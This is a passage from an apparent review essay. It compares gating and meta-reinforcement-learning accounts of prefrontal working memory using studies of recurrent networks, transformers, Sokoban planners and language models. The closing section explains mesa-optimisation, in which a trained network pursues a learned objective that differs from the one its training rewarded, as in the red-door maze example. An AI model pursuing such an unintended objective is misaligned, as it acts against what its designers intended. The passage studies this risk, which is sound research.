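*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) was an early demonstration that a recurrent network can learn working memory tasks from reward alone. In one task, the network received two stimuli about three seconds apart and had to choose the one with the higher frequency. It learned to do this, and its units' varied responses resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

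No outside controller operated this network's memory, but its units had their own multiplicative gates, like those of an LSTM. Song, Yang and Wang used these gates because they make recurrent networks easier to train. The result is therefore evidence that working memory doesn't need an external gate, though it may still need gates of some kind.

Later networks did without these gates too. Hattori and colleagues used plain recurrent units, which could carry recent outcomes from one trial to the next. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes networks of plain units, 80 percent excitatory and 20 percent inhibitory, with an actor and a critic as outputs. In one task, two goods appeared one after the other in random order, and the network had to remember the first offer while it received the second.

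These tasks require a network to protect a memory from new input, but not to choose which of several memories to replace. The 1-2-AX task does require this choice. In O'Reilly and Frank's 2006 comparison, the networks without gates took much longer to learn it than those with gates. So built-in gates seem to make selective updating easier to learn, but this result doesn't show that they are necessary.

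### Two items in the same neurons

A network can keep two items apart even if the same neurons store both. Suppose a card player's memory consists of two units, and the four suits are numbered 1 to 4. The first unit's activity is the trump suit plus the led suit, and the second's is the trump suit minus the led suit. If trump is 3 and the led suit is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. Half their sum gives the trump suit, and half their difference gives the led suit.

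If the next led suit is 2, the activities become 5 and 1. Both units have changed, but half their sum is still 3, so the memory of the trump suit is intact. Someone recording from either unit alone would conclude that the new card had disturbed it. On a graph with one axis for each unit, the trump suit and the led suit lie along perpendicular directions, so changing one doesn't change the other. Researchers call a set of such directions a subspace.

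*Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks trained to report the angles of two lines shown one after the other. The networks stored the two angles in nearly perpendicular subspaces. As the second line arrived, they moved their memory of the first into a different subspace, which left room for the new input. Both lines came through the same sensory channel, so without this move the second could have overwritten the first.

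Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) studied a harder case in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*. Their networks saw six pictures of objects in a row and reported whether each one matched the picture one, two or three steps earlier. Depending on the task, a match meant the same location, the same object or the same category. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and another type of gated network, using correct answers instead of rewards. All of them were more than 90 percent accurate on familiar objects from new viewing angles, although plain networks did worse than gated ones with the same number of parameters.

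The researchers then trained decoders to read a picture's properties from the network's activity at the moment the picture appeared. These decoders also worked when other pictures appeared, but they worked poorly on the same picture at later steps. The subspace that held a picture therefore depended on how long ago the network had seen it. At every step, the network shifted each memory to the subspace for its new age.

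This method avoids the hardest part of gating, which is deciding whether each input should replace something in memory and, if so, what. In the task Lei and colleagues used, every memory gets one step older whenever a picture appears, so the network can perform the same operation each time. The 1-2-AX task is harder because it requires that decision for each input.

Plain units can make that decision as well. Let $m$ be the stored content, $x$ the new input and $c$ a control signal, each either 0 or 1. The network can update its memory with

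$$m_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\, m - c) + \max(0,\, x + c - 1)$$

When $c$ is 0, the first term equals $m$ and the second is 0, so the memory keeps its content. When $c$ is 1, the first term is 0 and the second equals $x$, so the new input replaces the old content. Each term is an ordinary unit that outputs the sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is not positive. Together the two units work as a gate, without multiplication or a controller outside the network. The control signal $c$ can come from other recurrent units that have learned when an update is useful.

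### Is a learned slot a gate?

Recordings also show that the prefrontal cortex holds separate items in separate patterns of activity. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) summarises experiments in which animals had to remember a sequence of locations. Some patterns represented the present location, others the next one and others a later one. All were active at once, so the activity at a single moment contained the whole sequence.

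Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025), in *A tale of two algorithms*, call these subspaces activity slots. Their mathematical theory relates memories stored in synapses, as in the hippocampus, to memories stored in prefrontal activity. In this theory, prefrontal working memory consists of structured slots that the network can control. They also report that recurrent networks learn such slots in a range of sequence tasks, without having them built in.

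A slot holds an item, so it corresponds to a stripe in PBWM. A gate determines which item enters the slot and when. If a network learns controllable slots, it has also learned a form of gating, because some part of its activity must act as a gate, like $c$ in the equation above. Finding slots in the prefrontal cortex doesn't test PBWM's further claim that this control comes from the striatum and that dopamine trains it separately from the memory.

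The slots are relevant to PBWM's assumption that stripes are isolated from one another. Lei and colleagues point out that the subspaces in their networks share the same units and may overlap. If prefrontal slots share neurons in this way, the striatum could not select one by switching a single cluster on or off, and would have to push activity in a particular direction across many neurons. But the prefrontal recordings don't rule out stripes, since *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes the neural subspaces as possibly separate groups of neurons.

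Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, doubt that brains have slots, or dedicated storage places. They build on a network that stores each pattern in the connection weights of an individual neuron, and ask how it could achieve results similar to those of slots. This would move part of the memory from activity to synapses, so neither PBWM's stripes nor meta-RL's recurrent activity would fully explain it.

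### How learned gating and chunking raise capacity

People can keep only a few items in mind, and psychologists disagree about why. According to the slots theory, memory has a fixed number of places, usually about four, and people guess about any item that doesn't fit. According to the resource theory, all items share a pool of resources, so each memory becomes less precise as the number of items grows. PBWM looks like a slots model because it stores items in separate stripes. Soni and Frank tested whether it could learn to put several similar items into one stripe.

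In the coloured-bar task, the network has to recall the colour that went with a given angle. An added chunking layer receives the current colour together with the colours already in memory. If the current colour is close to a stored one, the layer settles on a blend of the two. Otherwise, it mostly copies the current colour. One stripe receives its input from this layer and another receives the exact colour. Dopamine trains the gates of both stripes, so the network can learn when to store a blend and when to store the exact colour.

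Suppose a network with two stripes is shown two similar greens and a red. It can blend the greens in one stripe and keep the red in the other. It can then report the red exactly, though its answers about the greens will be slightly wrong. Without this chunking, it would lose one of the three colours. In the simulations, when the other colours in a set were similar, the chunking networks made smaller errors about the remaining one.

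Soni and Frank trained at least 80 networks of each kind for 500 rounds of 100 trials, with up to two, three or four colours to remember. They then compared the chunking networks with altered versions of the same networks.

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| No chunking, two stripes | Little difference with two colours, but more guessing and fewer precise answers with three or four |
| No chunking, four stripes for four colours | More guessing than a chunking network with four stripes |
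| No chunking, eight stripes for four colours | Slightly less guessing than a chunking network with two stripes, but no more precise answers |
| Dopamine dips much stronger than bursts | The chunking network no longer uses both stripes well and loses its advantage |

The two-stripe network without chunking did badly partly because it learned to leave stripes empty. With four colours and two stripes, it often had to answer questions about a colour it had not stored. The resulting dopamine dips weakened the preceding gate openings, including useful ones. A chunking network uses the same stripe for many colours, so that stripe's gates are rewarded more often.

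The eight-stripe network learned to open too many gates, because a correct answer rewarded every gate that had recently opened. When it answered, it read from an average of 2.53 stripes at once, compared with 1.08 for the two-stripe networks. The extra colours pulled its answers away from the right one.

To illustrate why learning gets hard, Soni and Frank consider a network that opens gates at random, one stripe for each colour and one when it answers. If there are $n$ stripes and $N$ colours, the chance that the first colour survives and the network then reads from the correct stripe is

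$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{N-1}$$

With four colours, the chance of a lucky success is about 6 percent for two stripes, 11 percent for four and 8 percent for eight. It rises until there is one stripe for each colour, then falls, and with 1,000 stripes it would be about 0.1 percent. Soni and Frank suggest, though they call the idea somewhat speculative, that people's memory capacity is small because managing storage is hard to learn, not because they have too few prefrontal neurons.

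Dopamine also influenced which strategy the networks learned. They slightly preferred to store the exact colour when there were two colours, and increasingly preferred the blend when there were three or four. With two colours, networks learned best when dopamine bursts and dips were equally strong. With more colours, they learned best when bursts were slightly stronger, because rewards were rarer. Soni and Frank think a similar imbalance could contribute to memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia, but they did not test this in patients.

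The model reproduces several patterns in human data. People's answers mix fairly precise reports with apparent guesses, and their reports drift towards colours they have recently seen. They remember an item better when it is recent, or when the others in the set are similar enough to chunk. In work by Nassar and colleagues, people also adjusted how much they chunked after feedback, and chunking helped more when there was more to remember. Imaging studies have found that prefrontal activity rises with the number of items, then falls once the number exceeds a person's capacity, which resembles the way the networks give up.

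These matches support learned gating as an explanation of how people use limited memory, but they are weak evidence that the gate must be separate, because every version of Soni and Frank's model had striatal gates, even when they removed chunking, added stripes or altered dopamine. They argue that earlier models with a single population of prefrontal neurons cannot select which item to store or recall. Yet the plain networks of Lei and colleagues learned to use the relevant earlier picture and ignore the others. Lei and colleagues also explain limited capacity differently, as interference between memories whose subspaces overlap.

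The model also starts with less experience than people do. Its connections are random at first, whereas people can do the colour task after hearing the instructions, with little or no practice. Soni and Frank reply that people acquire general gating habits during development and only need to adjust them to the task. Proponents of meta-RL say much the same about Harlow's monkeys, and in both cases it is uncertain what earlier learning contributed.

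### Do separate gates help with new items?

A separate gate might make memory more flexible. A card player who updates their memory of the led suit at every trick could follow the same rule with an unfamiliar deck, because the rule depends only on when someone plays a card. PBWM can learn such rules, as when Soni and Frank's network chooses a stripe by a bar's angle, whatever its colour. The essay *Cognitive Control* adds that gating models can reuse a gating policy in new tasks. A network that mixed an item's role with its content might have to learn each combination separately.

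Supporters of recurrent networks can reply that suitable training produces the same flexibility. *Brain-like slot representation for sequence working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that some standard networks learned fixed slots for the items in a sequence and could then handle sequences of new lengths. In the networks of Lei and colleagues, the same operation moved different pictures from one age to the next. Their plain networks also represented objects in much the same way across tasks, whereas their gated networks used different representations for each task. So built-in gates don't automatically make a memory more reusable. Soni and Frank themselves cite work by Traylor and colleagues in which transformers, a network design without striatal gates, learned a gating policy like PBWM's.

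However, ordinary training does not reliably find the flexible solution. In the same study of sequence memory, other networks with standard designs and training stored items in subspaces that changed over time, and these networks failed on sequences of new lengths. Every type of network that Lei and colleagues tested also did much worse with unfamiliar objects, although the cause could be poor recognition rather than poor memory.

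Separate gates are therefore probably unnecessary for flexible memory, but they may make it easier to learn. An animal whose brain already had addressable stores would not have to learn them over a long series of tasks. Meta-RL is compatible with this, since evolution could have given the recurrent network a structure that favours such stores. A fair comparison would train PBWM and plain recurrent networks from reward on the same tasks, withhold some item-role pairings, and measure how much practice each needed before it could handle the withheld pairings.

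## Learning algorithms inside trained recurrent networks and transformers

An experimenter can freeze every connection in an artificial network, record from every unit and change any unit, none of which is possible in a brain. The three accounts of the prefrontal cortex differ on what such networks should contain. According to meta-RL, a learning algorithm should appear without anyone designing it whenever an agent has a memory, receives its past actions and rewards as inputs, and trains on varied but related tasks. Gating theory implies that an agent that keeps track of several things also needs selective storage and readout, which its designers must build in or training must produce early. If the predictive account is right, the outer loop doesn't need reward, and learning to predict should be enough to produce the memory that fast learning relies on.

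### Reinforcement learning used twice

In *RL$^2$*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) proposed almost the same method as Wang and colleagues did with their bandit network that year. The name refers to slow reinforcement learning that produces a fast reinforcement learner. Their recurrent network received the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. It spent several episodes in each environment, and its activity carried over between episodes and reset only when the environment changed.

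Training maximised the total reward over all the episodes in one environment. In a maze with a hidden target, for example, the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that this objective has no explicit term for exploration. The network has to explore because doing so increases its reward in later episodes.

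Duan and colleagues compared the trained networks with hand-designed algorithms on bandit tasks whose reward probabilities were drawn at random. The table gives the average total reward.

| Bandit | Random choice | UCB | Gittins indices | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

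The network could slightly outscore Gittins indices on short problems because that method assumes an endless series of pulls. On the longest problem it fell clearly behind. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed just as well as that method. So the network could carry out a better algorithm than the one it had learned from reward. This is a warning for meta-RL as a theory of the brain, since the three conditions may produce an inner learner that is not very good.

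### How Bayesian is the inner learner?

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training reaches the Bayesian optimum that Binz and colleagues describe. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour, and trained ten LSTM networks on each task in episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian learner.

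The researchers then asked whether the network and the ideal learner also worked in the same way. Like Kuo and colleagues, they trained functions to translate the states of each into states of the other. If a translated state leads to the same outputs as the original, one system can simulate the other. Translations from the network to the ideal learner worked well, but those in the opposite direction were often less accurate.

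A coin-toss example shows what probably went wrong. Suppose every bias is equally likely beforehand. After two heads and one tail, the ideal learner predicts heads with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, whatever the order of the tosses. It needs only the two counts, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. An LSTM can be in a different state after each sequence and still predict 0.6 both times, and training rewards correct predictions without penalizing the network for retaining the order. No function can map the ideal learner's single state to both of the network's states.

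Untrained networks also did surprisingly well on one part of the bandit comparison. A large recurrent network with random connections tends to enter a different state after each history, so a translator can recover the right counts from it even though the network doesn't use them. Similarly, decoding a probability from recorded prefrontal activity does not show that the animal's circuits calculated it.

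### Learning when to think

The networks described so far respond immediately, whereas people often pause before a hard choice. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a meta-RL network the option to pause. Their agent moved through a 4 × 4 maze with a hidden reward. Each time it found the reward, it was moved to a random position and had to return to the reward. A new maze began after 20 seconds.

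Instead of taking a step, which lasted 400 milliseconds, the agent could run a "rollout", in which it imagined up to eight of its own actions while a learned model of the maze predicted where each would lead. The imagined path then became an input to the network and changed its activity. A rollout took 120 milliseconds, so it was worthwhile only if it saved more than 0.3 steps on average.

Five agents were trained on 8 million episodes, and their weights were then frozen. The agents chose a rollout in about 30 percent of their decisions, mostly when they were far from the goal or had just started a new trip. Their reward fell when rollouts were forbidden, and also when the number of rollouts stayed the same but their timing was shuffled, so the agents had learned when a rollout was worth the time it took.

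The rollouts affected behaviour much like an actor-critic update. The first action of an imagined path became more likely if the path reached the goal and less likely if it did not. Ordinary actor-critic learning makes such a change in the weights, but here it happened entirely in the network's activity.

Jensen and colleagues also gave the task to 94 people. The participants paused longer when the agent was more likely to run a rollout, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.19) and fell to 0.07 after the researchers accounted for distance to the goal. The agents learned from reward when to run a rollout, but the researchers built in the ability to run one, and the agents learned their model of the maze by predicting their next position and the goal's location. The agent therefore combines meta-RL with the predictive account.

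### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Other agents learned to plan without a built-in way to do so. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network on this game using model-free reinforcement learning. The network had three layers of LSTM units arranged in a grid like the board, and it ran through all the layers three times before each move. It did better when it had extra time at the start of a level, which suggested planning but did not prove it.

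In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves in a network of this design. They trained simple decoders to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square and from which side the agent would next enter the square. The decoders predicted these events much better from the network's activity than from the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

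To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and added activity that marked the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30 percent. Getting the agent to push a box along the long route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent.

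*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of units covering the whole board, 59 represented future movements. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few moves, which lets another route replace it.

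This network's built-in gates take part in the planning, so the same units both control memory and carry out the plan. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has passed. The activity then shifts to a short-term channel, mainly through one of the LSTM's gates.

The Sokoban results are strong evidence that model-free training can produce a planner inside a network, an algorithm quite different from the one used to train it. A network with such a planner is a candidate for what AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. But the rules of Sokoban never change and the whole board is visible, so the network does not have to learn anything from reward during a level. The learned planner is therefore only one part of what meta-RL predicts.

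### How attention replaces recurrent memory

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no recurrent activity in its standard form. It receives a sequence of items called tokens, which can be words or, for an agent, records of past actions and rewards. At each position $i$, the network calculates a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of which are lists of numbers. The query describes what the position is looking for, the key describes what it offers to others, and the value is the content it passes on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the position then collects

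$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the weights for each $i$ add up to 1. A transformer usually has several layers, each with several sets of queries, keys and values called heads.

Attention can do the same calculation as the self-connected unit that tracked $b$ in the bandit example. Suppose a transformer stores the five outcomes as separate tokens with the values +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, where +1 favours the left arm and −1 the right. If attention at the next position weights all five equally, it produces their average, 0.2. Multiplying this average by the number of trials and by ln 3, the size of each step in $b$, gives 1.10, the value of $b$ after the fifth trial.

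The recurrent unit carries a running total forward, while the transformer recalculates the total from the full record. A recurrent network therefore has to select what to keep when an event happens, but a transformer can do so later, as long as the event is still within the input it can process. The weights stay fixed in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as a division between the weights, which store a general procedure from training, and the activations, which store what the network has extracted from the current input.

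### In-context reinforcement learning

In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning from actions and rewards. Unlike the networks of Duan and colleagues, many transformers that learn this way are not trained to maximise reward. In algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to imitate another agent's actions over the whole course of that agent's learning, from early failures to later successes. A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is given a record of exploration in a task and learns to predict the best action in that task. The record can even come from random behaviour, because the best actions used as training targets are supplied separately.

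Like the predictive networks of Kuo and colleagues, this suggests that the outer loop does not have to use reward. But animals rarely receive the best action as a training signal, so reward remains a more plausible signal for them than for a transformer.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used the DPT method to study what the inner learner does. They trained small three-layer transformers to find a reward in grids and branching mazes, then tested the best of five in new mazes whose states looked unfamiliar. After seeing the reward once, the transformer navigated to it almost perfectly in the grids. It also took shortcuts through places missing from the record in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random behaviour. A standard reinforcement learner that trained repeatedly on the same record did worse.

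The inner learner matched neither of the usual types, which either follow estimates of value or plan a path to the goal. Following values requires useful estimates throughout the maze, but in the branching mazes Fang and Rajan could decode reliable ones only within two or three steps of the reward. Planning a path requires information about the steps between the current position and the goal, but the transformer still chose correctly when the researchers blocked attention to those steps.

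In the grids, the transformer seems to work out where each state lies in space, calculate the angle to the goal and move in that direction. In the branching test maze, only six of the 127 states, those on the route from the root to the reward, require a move into a branch. From the others, the best move is back towards the root. The transformer takes advantage of this by marking the memories on the route to the reward as it reads the record. When it chooses a move, it checks whether a marked memory matches its current position, and heads for the root if none does.

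So the transformer does part of the computation in advance and stores the result with the memory. Fang and Rajan contrast this with earlier work that inferred model-based planning from the behaviour of meta-RL agents. Their result is a good reason to distrust that inference when it rests on behaviour alone, though it doesn't show that those agents didn't plan.

### Prediction errors in language models

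Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of text, which makes them an unplanned test of the idea that prediction is enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) tested Llama 3 70B on a simple two-step choice task, presented in text with rewards reported after each choice. The model performed well above chance over 30 rounds and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

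The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders to look for a temporal-difference error in the model's activity. These networks separate the activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, from layer 34 of 80, correlated with the prediction error of a standard reinforcement learner (r = 0.58). Switching it off made the model's choices worse and less like that learner's. In a grid task, switching off four similar features made the model worse at predicting another agent's moves, while switching off unrelated features from the same layers made little difference.

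A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and a feature that marks surprising events in general might produce part of the correlation. The interventions are stronger evidence, and play the same role as the blocking experiment did for dopamine. The model's outer loop contained no reward from these tasks, so the result suggests that training on prediction can produce something like reinforcement learning. However, the internet contains much text in which people learn from their successes and failures, and predicting it well may require imitating that kind of learning.

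Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals when the model only had to predict the next item in sequences with no rewards. This resembles Costa and colleagues' finding that dopamine in rats can signal errors in predicting neutral sounds.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "dopamine neurons" that encode a related signal while a model works through a problem. To measure the signal, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of its answer and let it finish many times from that point. They took the proportion of successes as the value of the partial answer, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error. This signal tracks whether the current attempt is going well, but does not by itself show that the model learns from earlier rewards in its input.

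*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes how in-context learning works as still an open question. Some well-known results come from transformers whose weights researchers set by hand, so they show which algorithms a transformer could run but not which ones training produces.

### Task diversity and failure outside training

Meta-RL requires varied tasks, and research on transformers helps to explain why. An agent that trains on only four bandits can memorise all four and use its first few rewards to work out which one it faces. If it trains on thousands, estimating the current bandit's odds is easier than memorising every bandit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found, across many conditions, that transformers shifted from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks grew.

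The range of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on linear regression problems in which each task corresponds to a direction in space. Transformers trained on too narrow a range solved new tasks within that range but failed on tasks that pointed the opposite way. Once training covered directions up to about 120 degrees from the centre, they could solve the opposite tasks too. Deeper transformers needed the same range. With too little diversity in the training tasks, transformers failed even on new tasks within the range and relied only on what their weights had memorised.

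Task diversity can also speed up training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) found that networks learn what the tasks share first and then pick up the differences much faster. This fits the idea that an animal with varied experience learns a new kind of task more quickly. But these studies used prediction problems that gave the networks their examples. A reinforcement learner's own choices determine what it sees, so a bad early strategy can keep it from getting the evidence it needs.

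An inner learner can also be confidently wrong when a new task follows different rules from the tasks it was trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as acting in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". The unit that tracks $b$ assumes that one arm pays 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, and it cannot represent the possibility that these rules have changed. Suppose both arms now pay half the time, and the left arm pays three times in a row, which has a one in eight chance. The unit will then assign a probability of 27/28, or 0.96, to the left arm being better, although neither arm is.

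Even on familiar tasks, good performance can hide departures from the Bayesian ideal. Under idealised assumptions, a DPT should do posterior sampling. In a bandit this is Thompson sampling, where the agent samples a set of odds from its current beliefs and picks the arm that would be best under those odds. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two consequences. The agent's choices should not depend on details of its history that carry no information about the odds, such as the order of the rewards, and it should not expect to change its mind in a particular direction.

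The bandit with reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 illustrates the second condition. After one reward on the left, the probability that left is better is 0.75. Another choice of left will either be rewarded, with probability 0.625, and raise this probability to 0.9, or go unrewarded, with probability 0.375, and lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as before. If the average were higher, the learner should already have been more confident that left is better.

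Chen and colleagues trained a standard DPT and two variants that also predict rewards, which let the researchers use them to simulate future outcomes. All three failed every test of the first condition, and the two variants failed nearly every test of the second. Making the network ignore the order of its history did not fix this. One variant learned to predict the reward of the best arm, so its simulated outcomes may be too optimistic, which could explain its failures on the second condition. The other variant learned to predict the next action and reward in records of an expert's choices, and its failures are harder to explain away.

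With 5,000 samples each, the tests can detect very small deviations, so the tiny p-values do not mean that the networks were far from the ideal. In one type of bandit, the variant trained on expert records earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. Together with the LSTM results of Mikulik and colleagues, this suggests that training pushes networks towards Bayesian performance without requiring them to reach it through Bayesian computation.

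### Gates in a two-layer transformer

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, tested whether a transformer would learn gating even though it can look back at everything and so might not need it. The team, which included PBWM's co-creator Michael Frank, adapted a working memory task called reference-back. The network has to keep two memory registers up to date, each holding one symbol. Every item in the sequence names a register and a symbol, and the network reports whether that symbol matches the one in the register. The item also carries an instruction to store the symbol afterwards or ignore it.

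Suppose register 0 holds symbol 4 and register 1 holds symbol 3.

| Item | Answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, symbol 5 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Store, register 1, symbol 3 | Same | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore, register 0, symbol 5 | Same | 5 | 3 |

As in the 1-2-AX task, the network must update one memory while protecting another. Both registers use the same symbols, so a symbol alone does not determine which register it belongs in.

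The researchers used a simple transformer with two layers, two attention heads in each layer and nothing else between the layers. They trained it on 100,000 sequences, each shown 60 times, and gave it the correct answer to every same-or-different question. The best shortcut they could think of would score 80 percent, but the network they analysed got every answer right on new sequences.

The transformer's first layer gathers each item's parts in one place. When it processes a symbol, 85.8 percent of its attention goes to that item's own instruction, register and symbol. The second layer then directs 70.2 percent of its attention to the item that last updated the register in question.

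Keys act as input gates in this second layer. Items with a store instruction averaged 86.8 percent of the attention, and items with an ignore instruction averaged 0.4 percent. The keys also contain the register, much like the address of a stripe in PBWM. Items that named the right register received 92.5 percent of the attention, and items that named the other register received 3.3 percent. Queries act as output gates because they determine which address the network reads from.

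Attention percentages only show which words the network attends to, so the researchers also used path patching to test cause and effect. They ran the network on a sequence and on a copy with one word changed, then replaced the affected keys or queries in the first run with those from the second, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Word changed | Part transferred | Effect on the second layer |
|---|---|---|
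| "Store" to "ignore" in the item that holds the needed symbol | Keys | Attention left that item in every test |
| The register in that item | Keys | Attention left that item in every test |
| The register in the current question | Query | Attention moved to the symbol stored for the other register in every test |
| The instruction or symbol in the current question | Query | Attention did not change |

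In the first three cases, the network's answer also changed to match the altered sequence. This is much more direct evidence of gating than anyone has from a brain, because the researchers could change the gate's signal without changing the stored content.

The team then trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five reached 100 percent accuracy and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 percent. The perfect networks generally did better on the patching tests, and three of them fully passed them less than halfway through training. Some of the others did very badly, scoring as low as 49 percent. In many networks the gates appeared suddenly, just as errors dropped sharply. So learned gates seem to help a network solve the task perfectly, but it can get most answers right without them.

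The transformer resembles PBWM only in part. Ignored and outdated symbols remain in its input, but the network does not attend to them, so its input gates control only whether it can find an item later. It therefore does not have PBWM's tradeoff between updating quickly and staying stable. Traylor and colleagues also did not test whether the gates would work with a third register or new symbols. They mention that similar transformers in another study learned a simpler memory task but did poorly on sequences unlike those in training.

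### Gates and an inner learner in one network

The networks of Traylor and colleagues received no reward, either as a teaching signal or as an input. They learned when to store and recall information, but the task did not require them to find out which actions were rewarded. A network can evidently learn gates without containing a reinforcement learner. Conversely, the plain recurrent networks of Hattori and colleagues, which had no built-in gates, learned to follow changing rewards.

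A network can also have both a gate and an inner learner. The Sokoban network uses its gates to move parts of a plan from long-term to short-term storage. The transformer of Fang and Rajan marks the memories that lie on the route to the reward and does not use the rest when it chooses, much as the keys in the reference-back task separate what the network should use from what it should not. Evidence for a gate is therefore not evidence against an inner learner, or the reverse, because the gate selects information and the inner learner determines what to do with it.

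It is less clear whether gates have to develop before an inner learner, as the gating account suggests. Researchers could test this by training an agent from reward on two bandits at once. They would label each trial with one of the bandits and mark some outcomes as meaningless. To do well, the agent would have to update its estimate for one bandit, keep its estimate for the other unchanged and ignore the meaningless outcomes. The researchers would save copies of the network throughout training. They would use path patching to look for gates in each copy, and test it on new bandits with its weights frozen to look for an inner learner. If the gates consistently appeared first, they would look like a precondition for learning several things at once. If the gates and the inner learner appeared together, selective storage would be better described as part of the learning algorithm.

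## What the accounts imply for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Meta-RL is relevant because a network that has learned to learn might also have learned to pursue a goal its training did not reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this concern in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

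### Base objectives and learned objectives

Training searches through possible weights for a network that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected reward. The trained network is a mesa-optimiser if it also runs a search, for instance over possible plans, and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This objective, which no programmer specifies, is the mesa-objective, or learned objective.

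Their example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks doors still finds one, while the other may go just as skilfully to a red object. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the designers want.

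Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect mesa-optimisers when tasks vary. Suppose training can do a total amount $P$ of optimisation, and the environment comes in $N$ versions that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do an amount $x$ of optimisation for itself costs $f(x)$, and training has to spread the remainder over all $N$ versions. Each version then receives

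$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If the budget $P$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$, the best $x$ is 1 for two versions, 5 for ten and 10 for 20. With 20 versions, the whole budget goes into building the inner optimiser. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. It adds that memory favours mesa-optimisation, because a network can then store intermediate results.

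Meta-RL also requires varied tasks and a memory. Hubinger et al. thought the 2016 work by Wang et al. and Duan et al. seemed closer to producing mesa-optimisers than any other machine learning research, but did not call the networks in that work mesa-optimisers.

### The 2020 debate

In August 2020, Adam Scholl summarised the prefrontal theory on an online AI safety forum, drawing on the 2018 paper and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of its authors. Scholl saw the result as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards it. A second learning algorithm had appeared under very general conditions, although the researchers had not set out to build one.

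Rohin Shah replied that this was basic reinforcement learning theory. When the agent cannot see which option is better, as in the earlier two-target example, a good policy has to depend on history, so any training method that works should find such a policy.

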